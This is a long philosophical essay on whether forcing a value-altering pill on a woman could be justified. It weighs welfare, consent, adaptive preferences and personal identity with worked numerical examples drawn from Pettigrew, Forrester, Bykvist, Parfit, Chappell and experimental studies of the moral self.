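He prefers parenthood at every point, so he would welcome the nudge beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. But if he adopts, he will value his life at only 12. If he doesn't, he will value it at 120, with slight regret that it could have been a little better. He seems better off not adopting.

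Approval is comparative, so someone can approve of a change and still have a low opinion of the life that results. For example, a pill might make the woman dislike her new life but detest her old one. She would then be glad of the pill even though she enjoyed hardly anything.

### Pettigrew's weighted test

Pettigrew thinks we should ask people whether they approve both before and after the change, but they shouldn't answer only from the values they have at the time. On his view, a person is made up of past, present and future selves, and the present self decides for them all, much as the head of an activist group decides for members who disagree about its aims. The present self should weight the value each self places on an outcome and add up the results.

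In the simplest case there is only a present and a later self, and the weights add up to 1. If *w* is the weight of the present self, then

score of an outcome = *w* × its value to him now + (1 − *w*) × its value to him later.

In Pettigrew's Happy Parent case, a man now values the childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 128 and the childless life at 4. He finds it hard to recognise himself in the father he would become, so he gives his present self three times as much weight as his later one. Parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The childless life scores 12, because his values won't change if he doesn't adopt. So before he adopts, the test favours the nudge. Afterwards, it favours the nudge more strongly if he then gives more weight to the father he has become.

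With the same weights in Unhappy Parent, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and the childless life scores 120. The test therefore rules out the nudge, which asking twice failed to do.

The verdict in Happy Parent is more surprising, since Pettigrew began with a nudge of this kind as an example of what a good test should rule out. He accepts the nudge because he thinks the man should take his later self's values into account, and the man favours adopting once he does so using his own weights. The nudge then steers him towards what he has most reason to do by his own standards.

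But his present preference counts for very little. The test blocks the nudge only if 8*w* + 128(1 − *w*) is less than 12, so *w* must be greater than 116/120, or about 97 per cent. Even if he gives his present self 90 per cent of the weight, parenthood scores 20 and the nudge passes. If he would come to value fatherhood at 1,280 instead of 128, his present self would need about 99.7 per cent of the weight. As long as the later self gets any fixed share of the weight, a large enough gain will outweigh what the man wants now.

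We can apply the test to version one of the forced pill by treating the welfare figures as the values the woman places on each life. Her present self values the new life at −30, because it thwarts what she cares about, and her later self values it at 320. With a weight of three quarters on her present self's value and one quarter on her later self's, the new life scores −22.5 + 80 = 57.5, far below the 240 she gets without the pill. Even with equal weights it scores only 145.

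So Pettigrew's test protects her from this pill, but not from a stronger one. If her later self valued the new life at more than 1,050, the pill would pass the first half of the test with the same weights. The test reduces the influence of approval that the change produces but doesn't remove it, so anyone who wants a pill to pass has a reason to make its effects more intense. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. That would exclude a pill that made her cruel, but perhaps not one that made her a blissful servant.

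He designed the test for nudges, which people are free to resist. Forcing someone to take a pill surely needs at least as much justification. If a pill fails the test, we have good reason to think that forcing it on someone is wrong, but forcing it may still be wrong if it passes.

### Who sets the weights

The threshold of 97 per cent would matter less if people could choose any weights they liked, because the woman could then give her later self no weight, and no gain could outweigh her refusal. Pettigrew leaves the weights largely to the person choosing, but he imposes some obligations. She should normally give every self some weight. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, and more to future selves whom the decision particularly affects. Beyond that, she may favour the selves she identifies with, or treat them all as equally as possible.

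These obligations make her refusal look weak, since few decisions could affect her later self more than whether to take the pill. But it doesn't follow that other people may enforce them. Pettigrew discusses someone who cares so little about his retirement that a government official considers him irrational. If the man knows the arguments and disagrees, Pettigrew thinks the official should nearly always go by the man's own view of what is rational. Neglecting one's future self may be something like a moral failing, but governments don't usually nudge people out of moral failings such as lying to friends.

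If the same applies to the pill, the man who wants to force it on the woman has to use the weights she actually gives her selves, even if they are wrong. He can look for evidence of them in what she says and in her past choices. If she says she doesn't recognise herself in the person she would become, she probably gives that person very little weight. Her refusal is also evidence, because she knows what the pill would do. He could override it only by showing that she had misapplied her own weights, which would be very difficult. In practice, an informed refusal would nearly always block the pill, and her later approval would hardly ever justify overriding that refusal.

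The weights people give to their different selves also change along with their values. A father will probably give more weight to himself as a father than he would have before he adopted. This seems to bring back the original problem of which self to listen to. Pettigrew replies that someone deciding for other people has to consider what they value, but not how each of them would have weighed everyone's interests in making the decision. He thinks the same is true of someone deciding for his other selves.

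Many people have never set any weights. They haven't thought about how much their retirement matters compared with the present, let alone how much they owe to somebody with different values. Pettigrew distinguishes three views about nudging them. The strictest allows nudges only towards ends people already have. The most permissive also allows nudges towards ends they haven't settled on, whatever they would have decided. He rejects the permissive view because he worries about government power, but he is willing to accept an intermediate view, which requires strong evidence that people would have set weights that favour the nudge, both before and after it.

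The evidence would almost certainly be statistical. A government would find people who had thought the matter through, and assume that others with similar characteristics would decide as they had. Pettigrew isn't persuaded by the objection that this treats people as if their characteristics determined what they want. He says we can confidently predict that somebody will prefer an hour of pleasure to an hour of pain without denying that she is free to choose.

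Now suppose the woman has never thought about such pills and a friend is about to slip one into her tea. On the intermediate view, he would need to know how women like her weigh their later selves when they consider taking such a pill. He would have to ask women who hadn't taken it, because those who had might all tell him to go ahead, but the pill would have given them that opinion.

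## Whether the changed person's satisfaction counts as welfare

After taking the pill, the woman is satisfied with her life, and the utilitarian counts all of that satisfaction as welfare. On the preference-affecting view, none of it makes up for what she lost, because the pill created the desires that are now satisfied. Someone who rejects that view can still doubt that all of her satisfaction adds to her welfare as the utilitarian claims. Perhaps satisfaction counts for less when what she is satisfied with isn't worth wanting, or when she is making the best of a bad situation. And even if it counts in full, it may be impossible to say that a life she loves by her new values is better for her than one she loved by her old values.

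### The experience machine and the desire machine

Most people feel that plugging into Nozick's experience machine wouldn't be good for them, and desire theorists can explain why. Someone who wants to write a novel would only seem to write one in the machine, so the desire would go unsatisfied.

Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, describes a machine that, like Zinke's preference adjustment machine, leaves the world as it is and makes the user want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates her any more, and she isn't deceived, but she becomes lethargic because she never wants anything to be different. Her desires are satisfied and she takes pleasure in that, so hedonism and the desire-satisfaction theory both imply that she should enter. Zinke asked whether utilitarians should plug everybody in, whereas Forrester asks whether the changed person is well off at all, and he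 thinks she clearly isn't.

He thinks the problem arises even with ordinary changes of desire. If we judge a change by the desires someone has beforehand, nearly every change looks like a mistake, because a person who stops wanting something is less likely to get it. By that standard, we should have kept our childhood desires. If we judge it by the desires she has afterwards, she has more reason to want to take up woodworking than to want to go to Mars, since woodworking is easier. That seems sensible, but the same reasoning implies that it is best to want what is already the case.

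A desire theorist might accept only changes that make a person's desires more coherent. Entering the machine would then be a mistake, because the user's new desires don't grow out of her old ones. But an adult's desires aren't a more coherent version of a five-year-old's either, and Forrester thinks there was nothing wrong with acquiring them. Coherence is also easy to achieve, since someone with no desires has a perfectly coherent set. Even if coherence explained why nobody should enter the machine, it wouldn't show that the person inside has less welfare.

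### Weighting desires by fittingness

Forrester's solution is to treat desires as attitudes that can be fitting or unfitting, like fear and admiration. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. He thinks a desire represents its object as good, so the desire is more fitting the more desirable its object is. According to *The Desire Machine*, the more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more welfare it gives.

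Suppose each satisfied desire adds welfare equal to its strength multiplied by its fittingness, which runs from 0 to 1. Before a man enters the machine, he has six satisfied desires of strength 10, each with a fittingness of 0.8, so his welfare is 6 × 10 × 0.8 = 48 units. He comes out with ten satisfied desires of the same strength, each with a fittingness of 0.3, so his welfare falls to 10 × 10 × 0.3 = 30 units even though he has more satisfied desires.

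But the machine wouldn't stop at ten desires. Seventeen would give him 51 units, making him better off inside. Even at a fittingness of 0.01, 481 desires would be enough. To keep his verdict, Forrester has to give most of the machine's desires no weight. His claim that a desire for injustice couldn't give anyone welfare is plausible, but it is less obvious that a harmless enthusiasm, such as delight in the colour of the neighbour's cat, is worth nothing.

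Under these weights, whether the forced pill benefits the woman depends on what she comes to want. Suppose the figures in version one measure satisfaction before weighting, and her old desires have a fittingness of 0.8. Without the pill she has 240 × 0.8 = 192 units of welfare. With it she has 320 times the fittingness of her new desires, minus 24 for the old desires it thwarts. The pill therefore benefits her only if her new desires have a fittingness above 0.675. Desires for Arneson's sectarian sermons and mindless work may well fall short of that. But reading science seems a perfectly good thing to want, and if that desire has a fittingness of 0.8, she would have 232 units.

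With these weights, some pills that an ordinary desire theorist would reject also increase welfare. Suppose the contented, idle man who cares for nobody has 240 units of satisfaction at a fittingness of 0.3, which makes 72 units of welfare. A pill would give him 120 units of satisfaction at 0.9 but thwart 30 units of his old desires, still weighted at 0.3. His welfare would rise to 108 − 9 = 99 units, even though his unweighted satisfaction, minus the thwarted desires, would fall from 240 to 90.

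Forrester accepts that his proposal gives up pure subjectivism, the view that only a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. Facts about her still matter, because what is fitting can vary between agents. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him. But if what is fitting depends on what someone is like, long days of reading may become fitting for the woman to want once the pill has made her thrive on them, and her satisfaction may then count as welfare after all. Forrester would need to say which changes in a person alter what it is fitting for her to want.

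A subjectivist may also object that this view gives up part of the desire theory's appeal, which was that it let people's own concerns settle what is good for them. Someone else must now judge that the idle man's concerns are worth 0.3. The alternative, which Forrester mentions, is to insist that entering the desire machine is good for people and explain away the intuition that it isn't.

### Contentment with a restricted life

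Even without a machine, people's desires adjust to the world. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), calls preferences like the fox's adaptive, because people form them in response to restricted options. He asks why utilitarians should use people's wants to decide what to give them when the available options have already shaped those wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he expected never to have them, but a utilitarian will see no loss of welfare if someone keeps them from him, since he doesn't want them now.

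If a slave says he is content with his life, Elster would object to how he came to be content. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thinks adaptive preferences come from an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something unattainable, and his notion doesn't rely on any objective idea of welfare. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes the objection as one about autonomy.

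The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with the bad circumstances that the slave's contentment can hide. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities* (2007), they argue that people may adapt to such circumstances, which distorts their reports of satisfaction, and that what people are able to do and be gives a more objective picture. The slave can't leave, even if content. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a paper on young people who rejected higher education, adds that Sen and Nussbaum worry more about self-denial than about sour grapes. They want to consider what people have reason to value as well as what they do value.

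The woman's new preferences aren't adaptive in Elster's sense, since she had many options when the man forced the pill on her. But his worry about where preferences come from applies to her even more clearly than to the fox, because someone else gave her the desires. By Sen and Nussbaum's standard, though, little is wrong with her new life, since she is healthy and educated and could do something else if she wanted to.

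It is unclear how much the bad origin of a preference should reduce the value of satisfying it. Many people love the food they grew up with because there was nothing else to eat, and nobody thinks they enjoy it less for that reason. Breakey notes that few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. A slave who enjoys singing is surely better off than one who enjoys nothing. He is still worse off than he would be if he were free, and his enjoyment doesn't excuse his owner.

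Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad from another. Suppose a dancer loses the use of her legs and comes to care deeply about composing. Composing may now be better for her than dancing would be, even though dancing was better for the person she was before. Terlazzo can therefore agree with disabled people who say their adapted preferences are good for them, while still holding that such preferences can be objectionable.

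Terlazzo's view suggests that the man should have left the woman alone, but that her friends should now buy her science books instead of trying to persuade her to return to her old life. Both verdicts are attractive, but a utilitarian needs a single figure for her welfare, and Terlazzo's view seems to give one for each point in her life. Something else has to determine which figure the man should use in his decision.

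Anyone who discounts some satisfactions also has to trust somebody to decide which ones to discount. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that when theorists set stricter requirements for which desires count, they may encourage policies that override what people actually want. For example, a young man who turns down university may be persuading himself that he never wanted to go, or he may prefer repairing motorcycles. A professor judging his case may find the first explanation easier to believe even if the second is true.

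This is a particular danger with the pill, because people who want to change someone's values tend to have a low opinion of those values. The man could say that the woman loves her husband only because she grew up in a small town with few men, and reduce her 240 units for that reason. He would then have to apply the same test to the desires the pill gives her, and their origin is much worse.

### Choosing a life that changes one's preferences

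Even if her satisfaction counts in full whichever life she leads, we still have to compare a life she judges by one set of values with a life she judges by another. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) describes a person considering marriage who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) explains that marrying would give her high ideals of marriage, which her own marriage wouldn't meet. If she stayed single, her standards would be lower.

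He represents such cases with numbers for how much a person likes each life as a whole. Negative numbers mean that she dislikes it.

| | Her view of married life | Her view of single life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist compares how she would feel about marriage if she were married (−2) with how she would feel about single life if she were single (6). Single life is therefore better for her, although she will wish she had married. Her rating of 8 for marriage doesn't count, because she would give it only if she never married. On his view, how someone feels about a life she isn't leading is irrelevant to how good that life is for her.

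To say this, Bykvist has to give up the obvious-sounding principle that if someone would prefer one life to another whichever she led, that life is better for her. He shows that it conflicts with a second principle, which he keeps, that a life is good for someone if and only if she likes it while leading it. Suppose that if she marries, she will be indifferent to married life, at 0, and dislike the thought of single life, at −2. Her attitudes if she stays single are the same as before. She then prefers marriage whatever she does. But she would like her life if she were single and be indifferent to it if she were married, so marriage can't be better for her. By the same reasoning, Pettigrew's unhappy parent shouldn't adopt, though he would prefer parenthood at every point.

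Dennis McKerlie, in comments on Bykvist's first paper, thought that regret should count too. A man may be satisfied with his career and still deeply regret never writing a book that did justice to his best ideas. Bykvist considers a simple way to include regret, by subtracting the gap between the life a person leads and the life she would most like to have. In the table, single life would drop from 6 to 4 and marriage from −2 to −4, so she should still stay single. But suppose that, when single, she would value some third life at 100. The gap is then 94, and single life drops to −88, even though she likes it as much as before.

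Bykvist finds this implausible, and he thinks regret need not be counted separately because a person's feelings about her life as a whole already reflect it. McKerlie also suggested that unfulfilled preferences for other lives might make a life worse, to which Bykvist answers that "the absence of a good does not make a bad."

Regret makes no difference in the case of the forced pill, because the woman would be glad of whichever life she had. She is more like another of Bykvist's characters, a philosopher who can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden and will prefer whichever life he chooses.

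Bykvist ignores attitudes from lives a person doesn't lead, but his reason for doing so doesn't apply to her horror at the new life. If the man forces the pill on her at forty, she has already spent many years with her old values, and those years are as much a part of the life with the pill as the years of reading are. Bykvist's method seems at first to favour the pill, because it compares 290 with 240 and seems to treat her horror as an attitude from a life she won't lead. But he assumes for simplicity that people have the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and he says that his theory doesn't deal with conflicts over time or with the creation of new desires.

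He also has to compare how strongly one person would feel in different lives. This is easy if she would hate one life and love the other, but in version one she would like both. Bykvist points out that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. But few people could tell whether Jane's love was a fifth stronger, which is roughly the difference between 240 and 290.

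### The artist and the banker

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, doubts that preferences can provide a satisfactory measure of welfare. He is responding to Arneson's proposal that, for questions of justice, a person's welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences she would have for herself after ideal deliberation. This measure is appealing partly because it respects each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve observes that people also care about which preferences they have. A committed artist wants to go on appreciating art, and a loving husband wants to go on loving his wife. A measure that respects people's views should therefore include these preferences about preferences, but people can change those too.

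His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's preferences. Paul scores each combination of circumstances and preferences from 0, for the one he ranks lowest, to 1, for the one he ranks highest. By his present preferences, he gives his life as an artist 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. If he became the banker, he would give the banker's life 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, but this ignores his wish to remain someone who cares about art. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, becoming a banker lowers his welfare to 0.3, and we must still call him badly off by standards he has abandoned, even when he is a delighted banker. Voorhoeve thinks a compromise has both faults. Suppose we average Paul's preferences, weighted by how long he has them, and he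 spends thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker. Evening classes in art appreciation would still be good for him as a banker, though he would see no value in them.

Voorhoeve sets aside changes caused by coercion or by subverting a person's reasoning, because these might discredit her later view of her own welfare. This suggests that we could judge the woman's new life by her old values, which would make the pill very bad for her. But it seems odd to do so indefinitely. If she is still reading happily thirty years later, it is hard to believe that her life is going terribly because it doesn't suit the person she was at forty.

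Voorhoeve proposes to replace preferences with a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. The list includes health, leisure, time with family and friends, success in one's main endeavours, and the conditions for keeping or developing the values one wants. The man with the pill deprives the woman of that last good when he overrides her refusal. She also loses her marriage, but she gains leisure and perhaps success. Since Voorhoeve doesn't say how much each item counts, the list may not be enough to rank her two lives either.

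### Neither glad nor sad

Arneson's pill raises a similar doubt. When a friend swallows it by accident, nobody has wronged him, so Arneson's view that we should be neither glad nor sad is only about the friend's welfare. Someone who measures welfare by adding up satisfied desires should be glad for him, while Forrester would presumably be sad, since mindless work isn't especially desirable.

Arneson's verdict could mean that the two lives are equally good for the friend, or that they are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. To tell which, suppose the new life also includes a free holiday. If the lives were equal before, the holiday makes the new one better, and we should now be glad. But a holiday hardly seems enough to settle whether it is better to love philosophy and Sam or sermons and television. If we are still neither glad nor sad, the lives are incomparable.

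If the woman's two lives are incomparable as well, whether the man may force the pill on her depends on how utilitarians state their view. If an act is right whenever no alternative has a better outcome, both forcing the pill on her and leaving her alone are right. Under the traditional formula, an act is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, so neither is right, even though he has no other option. Utilitarians will presumably drop the traditional formula in this case, so he would be permitted but not required to force the pill on her.

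Changes that are each permitted in this way can together leave someone clearly worse off. Suppose the first pill takes her from a life worth 240 by her old values to one worth 290 by her new ones. Years later someone forces her to take a second pill, which restores her old values. By then her husband has remarried, and her life is worth only 150 by those values. If lives led under different values are incomparable, neither pill made her worse off. But by the same values, her life has gone from 240 to 150, so the two pills together left her 90 units worse off.

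For people who give consent some weight of its own, incomparability strengthens the case against the pill. The man needs a justification for overriding her refusal, and in version one the only possible justification is that her new life would be better for her. If the two lives are incomparable, the new one isn't better, so he has no justification. Her refusal can settle the matter even though a free holiday, added to one of two incomparable lives, wouldn't make that life better than the other. The holiday is one more good to include in the comparison, whereas her refusal is a reason why he may not act unless he shows that the comparison favours the pill.

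## Whether the person who benefits is the same person

Comparing the woman's new life with her old one assumes that both would be hers. But the pill takes away everything she loves, aims at and believes in, perhaps within an hour. One could say that she doesn't survive this, and that a different woman now has her body and memories and receives the 320 units. A commenter on St. Jules's essay took this view of the pill, and saw no essential difference between forcing it on someone and killing one person to make room for another.

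If that is right, version one is no longer the utilitarian's best case, because the gains and losses go to different people. The woman loses everything she had ahead of her so that somebody else can be happy.

### How much of her is left

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defines psychological connectedness as the holding of direct connections between a person's mind at one time and at another. There is a connection when she remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has a belief, desire or character trait she had before. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it is strong if, over a day, there are at least half as many connections as nearly everybody has from one day to the next.

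Strong connectedness can't be what makes someone the same person over a lifetime. A woman of seventy is strongly connected to who she was yesterday, and yesterday she was strongly connected to who she was the day before, but she may have few connections to who she was at twenty. On the psychological view of identity that Parfit describes, she is still the same person because overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which he calls psychological continuity, link the two ages.

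By this count the woman probably survives the pill. The next morning she still remembers her wedding, speaks the same languages and believes most of what she believed before. Parfit says there might be several thousand connections from one day to the next, and her values presumably account for well under half of them. But on a narrow version of the view, continuity must have its normal cause, so the pill breaks the continuity of her character because it tampers with her brain to produce a radical change she didn't want. Parfit prefers wider versions that accept abnormal causes, and even on the narrow version she keeps her memories in the normal way.

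If she had died, it would also follow that her husband is a widower and that giving her an antidote the next day would kill somebody. Both are hard to believe. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, points out that after a drastic change of character a man still seems to be his mother's son, own the same house and owe the same taxes.

But the argument doesn't require that she died. Parfit thinks connectedness matters as well as continuity. He could stop loving everyone he now loves without a break in continuity, and he would greatly regret that. He would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. So the woman may survive the pill and still lose much of what makes survival worthwhile.

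### The young Russian

In Parfit's best-known example of such a loss, a young Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

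Normally, a person can release us from a promise we made to them. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The middle-aged Russian is of sound mind, so it seems he can release his wife in the same way. But she may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that he is no longer there to release her. She would then be in the position of someone who promised to look after a friend's children and whose friend has since died.

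For Parfit, talk of successive selves marks a drop in connectedness, and the speaker can choose when it has fallen far enough. He doesn't claim that there are literally two husbands. The wife's way of talking still seems natural, and it bears on the forced pill. If the woman says afterwards that she doesn't mind what the man did, then on Chwang's account she gives up any right to compensation. But if the complaint belongs to her earlier self, her later self may be no more able to drop it than the old Russian is to cancel the promise.

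This favors earlier selves over later ones. The old Russian loses his estates because of a decision by someone whose ideals he no longer shares, and many people would think he should have some say.

### Discounting the gain

In his exchange with St. Jules, Chappell proposed treating loss of identity as a matter of degree. The more someone manipulates his values, he wrote, the less the future person is him, so a gain in welfare benefits him only if it outweighs that loss. He added that outside manipulation plausibly tends to disrupt continuity more than voluntary or natural development does.

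Chappell gave no formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Let *c* be the degree of connectedness between the woman before the pill and the woman after it, from 0 to 1, and multiply her later welfare by *c*. In version one, the pill benefits her only if

320*c* − 30 > 240,

so *c* must be above about 0.84. If *c* is 0.9, she gains 18 units. If it is 0.8, she loses 14. The 30 units stay at full value because they reflect what she cares about before the pill.

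The threshold is the same as for a discount on created satisfaction, but here the 320 units count for less because they are less fully hers. A pill that gave her a passion for astronomy and changed nothing else would hardly reduce *c*, so under Chappell's proposal nearly all of the pleasure it brought her would count.

The formula understates the case for the pill because it ignores how much she would change without it. Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about oneself in forty years than about oneself tomorrow, because the connections will be weaker. If connectedness averages 0.9 over the rest of her ordinary life, her 240 units count as 216, and the pill benefits her if *c* is above about 0.77.

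Multiplying by *c* may be too simple. Parfit calls the view that a half-connected future is half as good as ordinary survival "too crude". He imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the person who woke up, but he would welcome the change. But a man who lives for socialism and Wagner should dread merging with a Conservative who hates Wagner, because the resulting person would have no ear for music and no fixed political loyalty.

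So on Parfit's view, we also need to know what the woman thinks of the features she would gain and lose. She hates the prospect, which makes the forced pill look worse than the formula suggests. But it also means that identity explains only part of the harm. Much of the harm comes from destroying things she values, which is a reason against the pill apart from any question of identity.

Jeff McMahan's idea of time-relative interests is close to Chappell's proposal. McMahan holds that the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on the size of the good and on how closely her mind is tied to the mind that will enjoy it. This helps him explain why a newborn's death seems less bad than a young adult's, though the newborn loses more years. Each interest belongs to a particular time. If *c* is 0.5, the new life is worth only 130 units to the woman before the pill, so her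 interests then favour her old life. The morning after, her mind is closely tied to the new life, so her interests favour keeping it. McMahan's idea can therefore explain why both taking the pill and later having it reversed would be bad for her.

A large enough gain outweighs these discounts, just as it outweighs the discount on created satisfaction. A fixed penalty for replacing someone has the same weakness. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, supposes that the penalty is 1,000 units and that you could replace your child with one who would be happier by 1,500 units. The replacement would then be worth making, but people who love their children don't value them in that way.

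### Killing and replacement

A total utilitarian does not need to settle any of this. If the pill kills the woman and creates another, the first has −30 units and the second has 320, for a total of 290. If she survives, she has all 290 herself. The utilitarian also has no reason to multiply by *c*, because if only four fifths of the new life is hers, the other fifth still belongs to somebody and counts just as much.

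Philosophers discuss this indifference as "replaceability", and Peter Singer raised it in connection with animals. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy pig and breeds an equally happy one that would not otherwise have existed, total welfare is the same as if he had spared the first pig. Singer thinks the new animal's life can make up for the lost one. He argues that knowingly creating a miserable being seems bad, and that it is difficult to explain why creating a happy one isn't good. He applies this to animals that aren't self-conscious, but someone who cares only about total welfare will have trouble explaining why a large enough gain couldn't also justify replacing people.

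A utilitarian can make such replacements harder to justify by counting more losses. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it interrupts and thwarts important plans and projects, and that this could outweigh a slight increase in happiness from replacing someone. In version one, thwarting the woman's old values counts as a loss of 30 units. If the loss were really more than 80, the total would be lower with the pill than without it. This might persuade a utilitarian that the case is badly described, but it gives him no objection to the pill if he accepts the figures.

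The man with the pill can also deny that people are interchangeable. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* describes Connie, who is as indifferent about which person to save as she would be about choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell answers that a utilitarian can value each individual separately. On that view, the man could regret the loss of this particular woman and wouldn't see the newcomer as interchangeable with her. But if total welfare decides the matter, he would still force the pill on her.

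The identity argument is therefore more useful against people who accept trade-offs within a life but not between lives. They may have approved of version one because the woman herself gained. If someone else gains instead, they have the same reason to reject version one as version three.

### Losing one attachment

St. Jules accepts that values are part of who someone is, but he doesn't think the loss of identity explains why the pill is bad. People don't become someone else when they fall in love or stop loving, even though love is a very important part of them. A pill could also remove a person's most important desire while leaving her memories, intelligence and personality as they were. St. Jules thinks the loss could matter about as much, even though she has clearly survived.

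Suppose a pill removes only the woman's love for her husband, replaces it with something she enjoys more, and produces the same welfare figures. *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins, 2019) defines a radical change as a change in several core values or in some deeper feature of a person's psychology, so this might not be one. If *c* is 0.95, the woman scores 274, so the pill benefits her by 34 units on the simple formula. Someone who still thinks it harms her needs another explanation, and St. Jules finds one in the preference-affecting view.

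Chappell could reply that love for a husband matters more to a person's identity than most other connections, so losing it brings *c* below 0.84. But *c* would then measure how much she cares about what she lost, rather than how much of her mind carries over, and St. Jules would say that this was the objection from the start. An account based on identity also has to allow for good changes, such as growing up, that greatly reduce connectedness.

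### What people think makes someone the same

Experiments on how ordinary people judge identity support the idea that some parts of the mind matter more than others to being the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Different groups read about different effects on his mind, then rated whether the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

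In another of their studies, 209 people rated how much someone would change if a pill permanently removed a single trait, from 0 per cent (the same person) to 100 per cent (a completely different person).

| What the pill removes | Average change |
| --- | --- |
| Moral traits | 60.7% |
| Personality traits | 51.8% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% |
| Memories | 39.2% |
| Perceptual abilities | 37.7% |

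Moral traits also mattered most when 79 people considered how an old friend had changed over forty years. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one replication attempt, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, which succeeded.

These results suggest that people's reactions to the forced pill would depend on what it changed. They would probably say the woman was much the same if it made her prefer science to gardening, but many would say she was no longer the same person if it took away her conscience. Her marriage may be closer to the second case than the category of "desires" suggests, because losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent, while losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19 per cent.

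Using the percentages as values of *c* would be a mistake, however. People gave 29 per cent for no longer enjoying rock music, 28 for no longer enjoying a favourite food, 30 for forgetting how to play the piano and 20 for forgetting how to ride a bicycle. Those four small losses add up to 107 per cent, when 100 would already mean a completely different person. The participants were also judging other people. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories and desires may matter more to our sense of ourselves than to our friends' sense of us, so the woman could reasonably feel that she was losing herself even if her friends disagreed.

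People's judgements also depend on whether they think the change is for the better. Phineas Gage was a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848, and some who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Tobia gave each of 140 people one of two stories based on the accident. In one, a kind man becomes cruel, and in the other, a cruel man becomes kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average rating was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who became kind, though the size of the change was the same.

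Tobia then tested Parfit's Russian story on another 140 people. Half read the original, and half read about a young man who opposes socialism and later wants to give the land away. The original averaged 3.63 and the reversed version 2.85. All four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale, so these stories don't show that most people think a change of values makes someone a different person. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that people judge moral change, for better or worse, to disrupt identity more than memory loss does.

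Tobia sees two ways to interpret his results. If the direction of a change doesn't matter to identity, it is distorting people's intuitions, and we should trust those intuitions less. If it does matter, then whether someone is the same person depends partly on what is good. Either way, we can't use the judgement that the woman is a different person as independent evidence that the change was bad for her, since we may have judged her a different person because we disliked the change. In a follow-up, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, the direction of change also seemed to affect ethical judgements about neuroscience.

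Research on the "true self", the person someone supposedly is deep down, finds a similar bias. Newman, Bloom and Knobe reported in 2014 that people are more likely to see a change as reflecting someone's true self if it is morally good. Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. They measured the effect by partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for, after allowing for the other factors. When people had to choose between the true self and a surface self, the effect was 0.39 in the original and a smaller but still substantial 0.20 in the replication.

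In the other study, liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see a change towards liberal values as the true self emerging, and conservatives did the same for conservative values. The effect was 0.04 in the original and 0.35 in the replication, though Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale and let people describe themselves as independent.

The man with the pill presumably approves of the values it gives the woman, so he will likely think it brings out who she really was. Her husband may see her as a stranger. We can learn a good deal from these impressions about what each man admires, and they may explain why her husband grieves as if she had died. But neither impression shows who gets the 320 units, and even if the first man were right about her true self, she had still refused the pill.

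## When the extra welfare goes to other people

In version one, the man with the pill can at least claim to be doing the woman a favour. In versions two and three he can't, because the extra welfare goes to other people, and she gains nothing or ends up worse off.

Her later approval doesn't help him much either. She may be sincerely glad to spend her days working for others, but so was the unpaid servant whose pill made her long to serve. Even if she can drop her complaint afterwards, that doesn't show anyone was entitled to her work.

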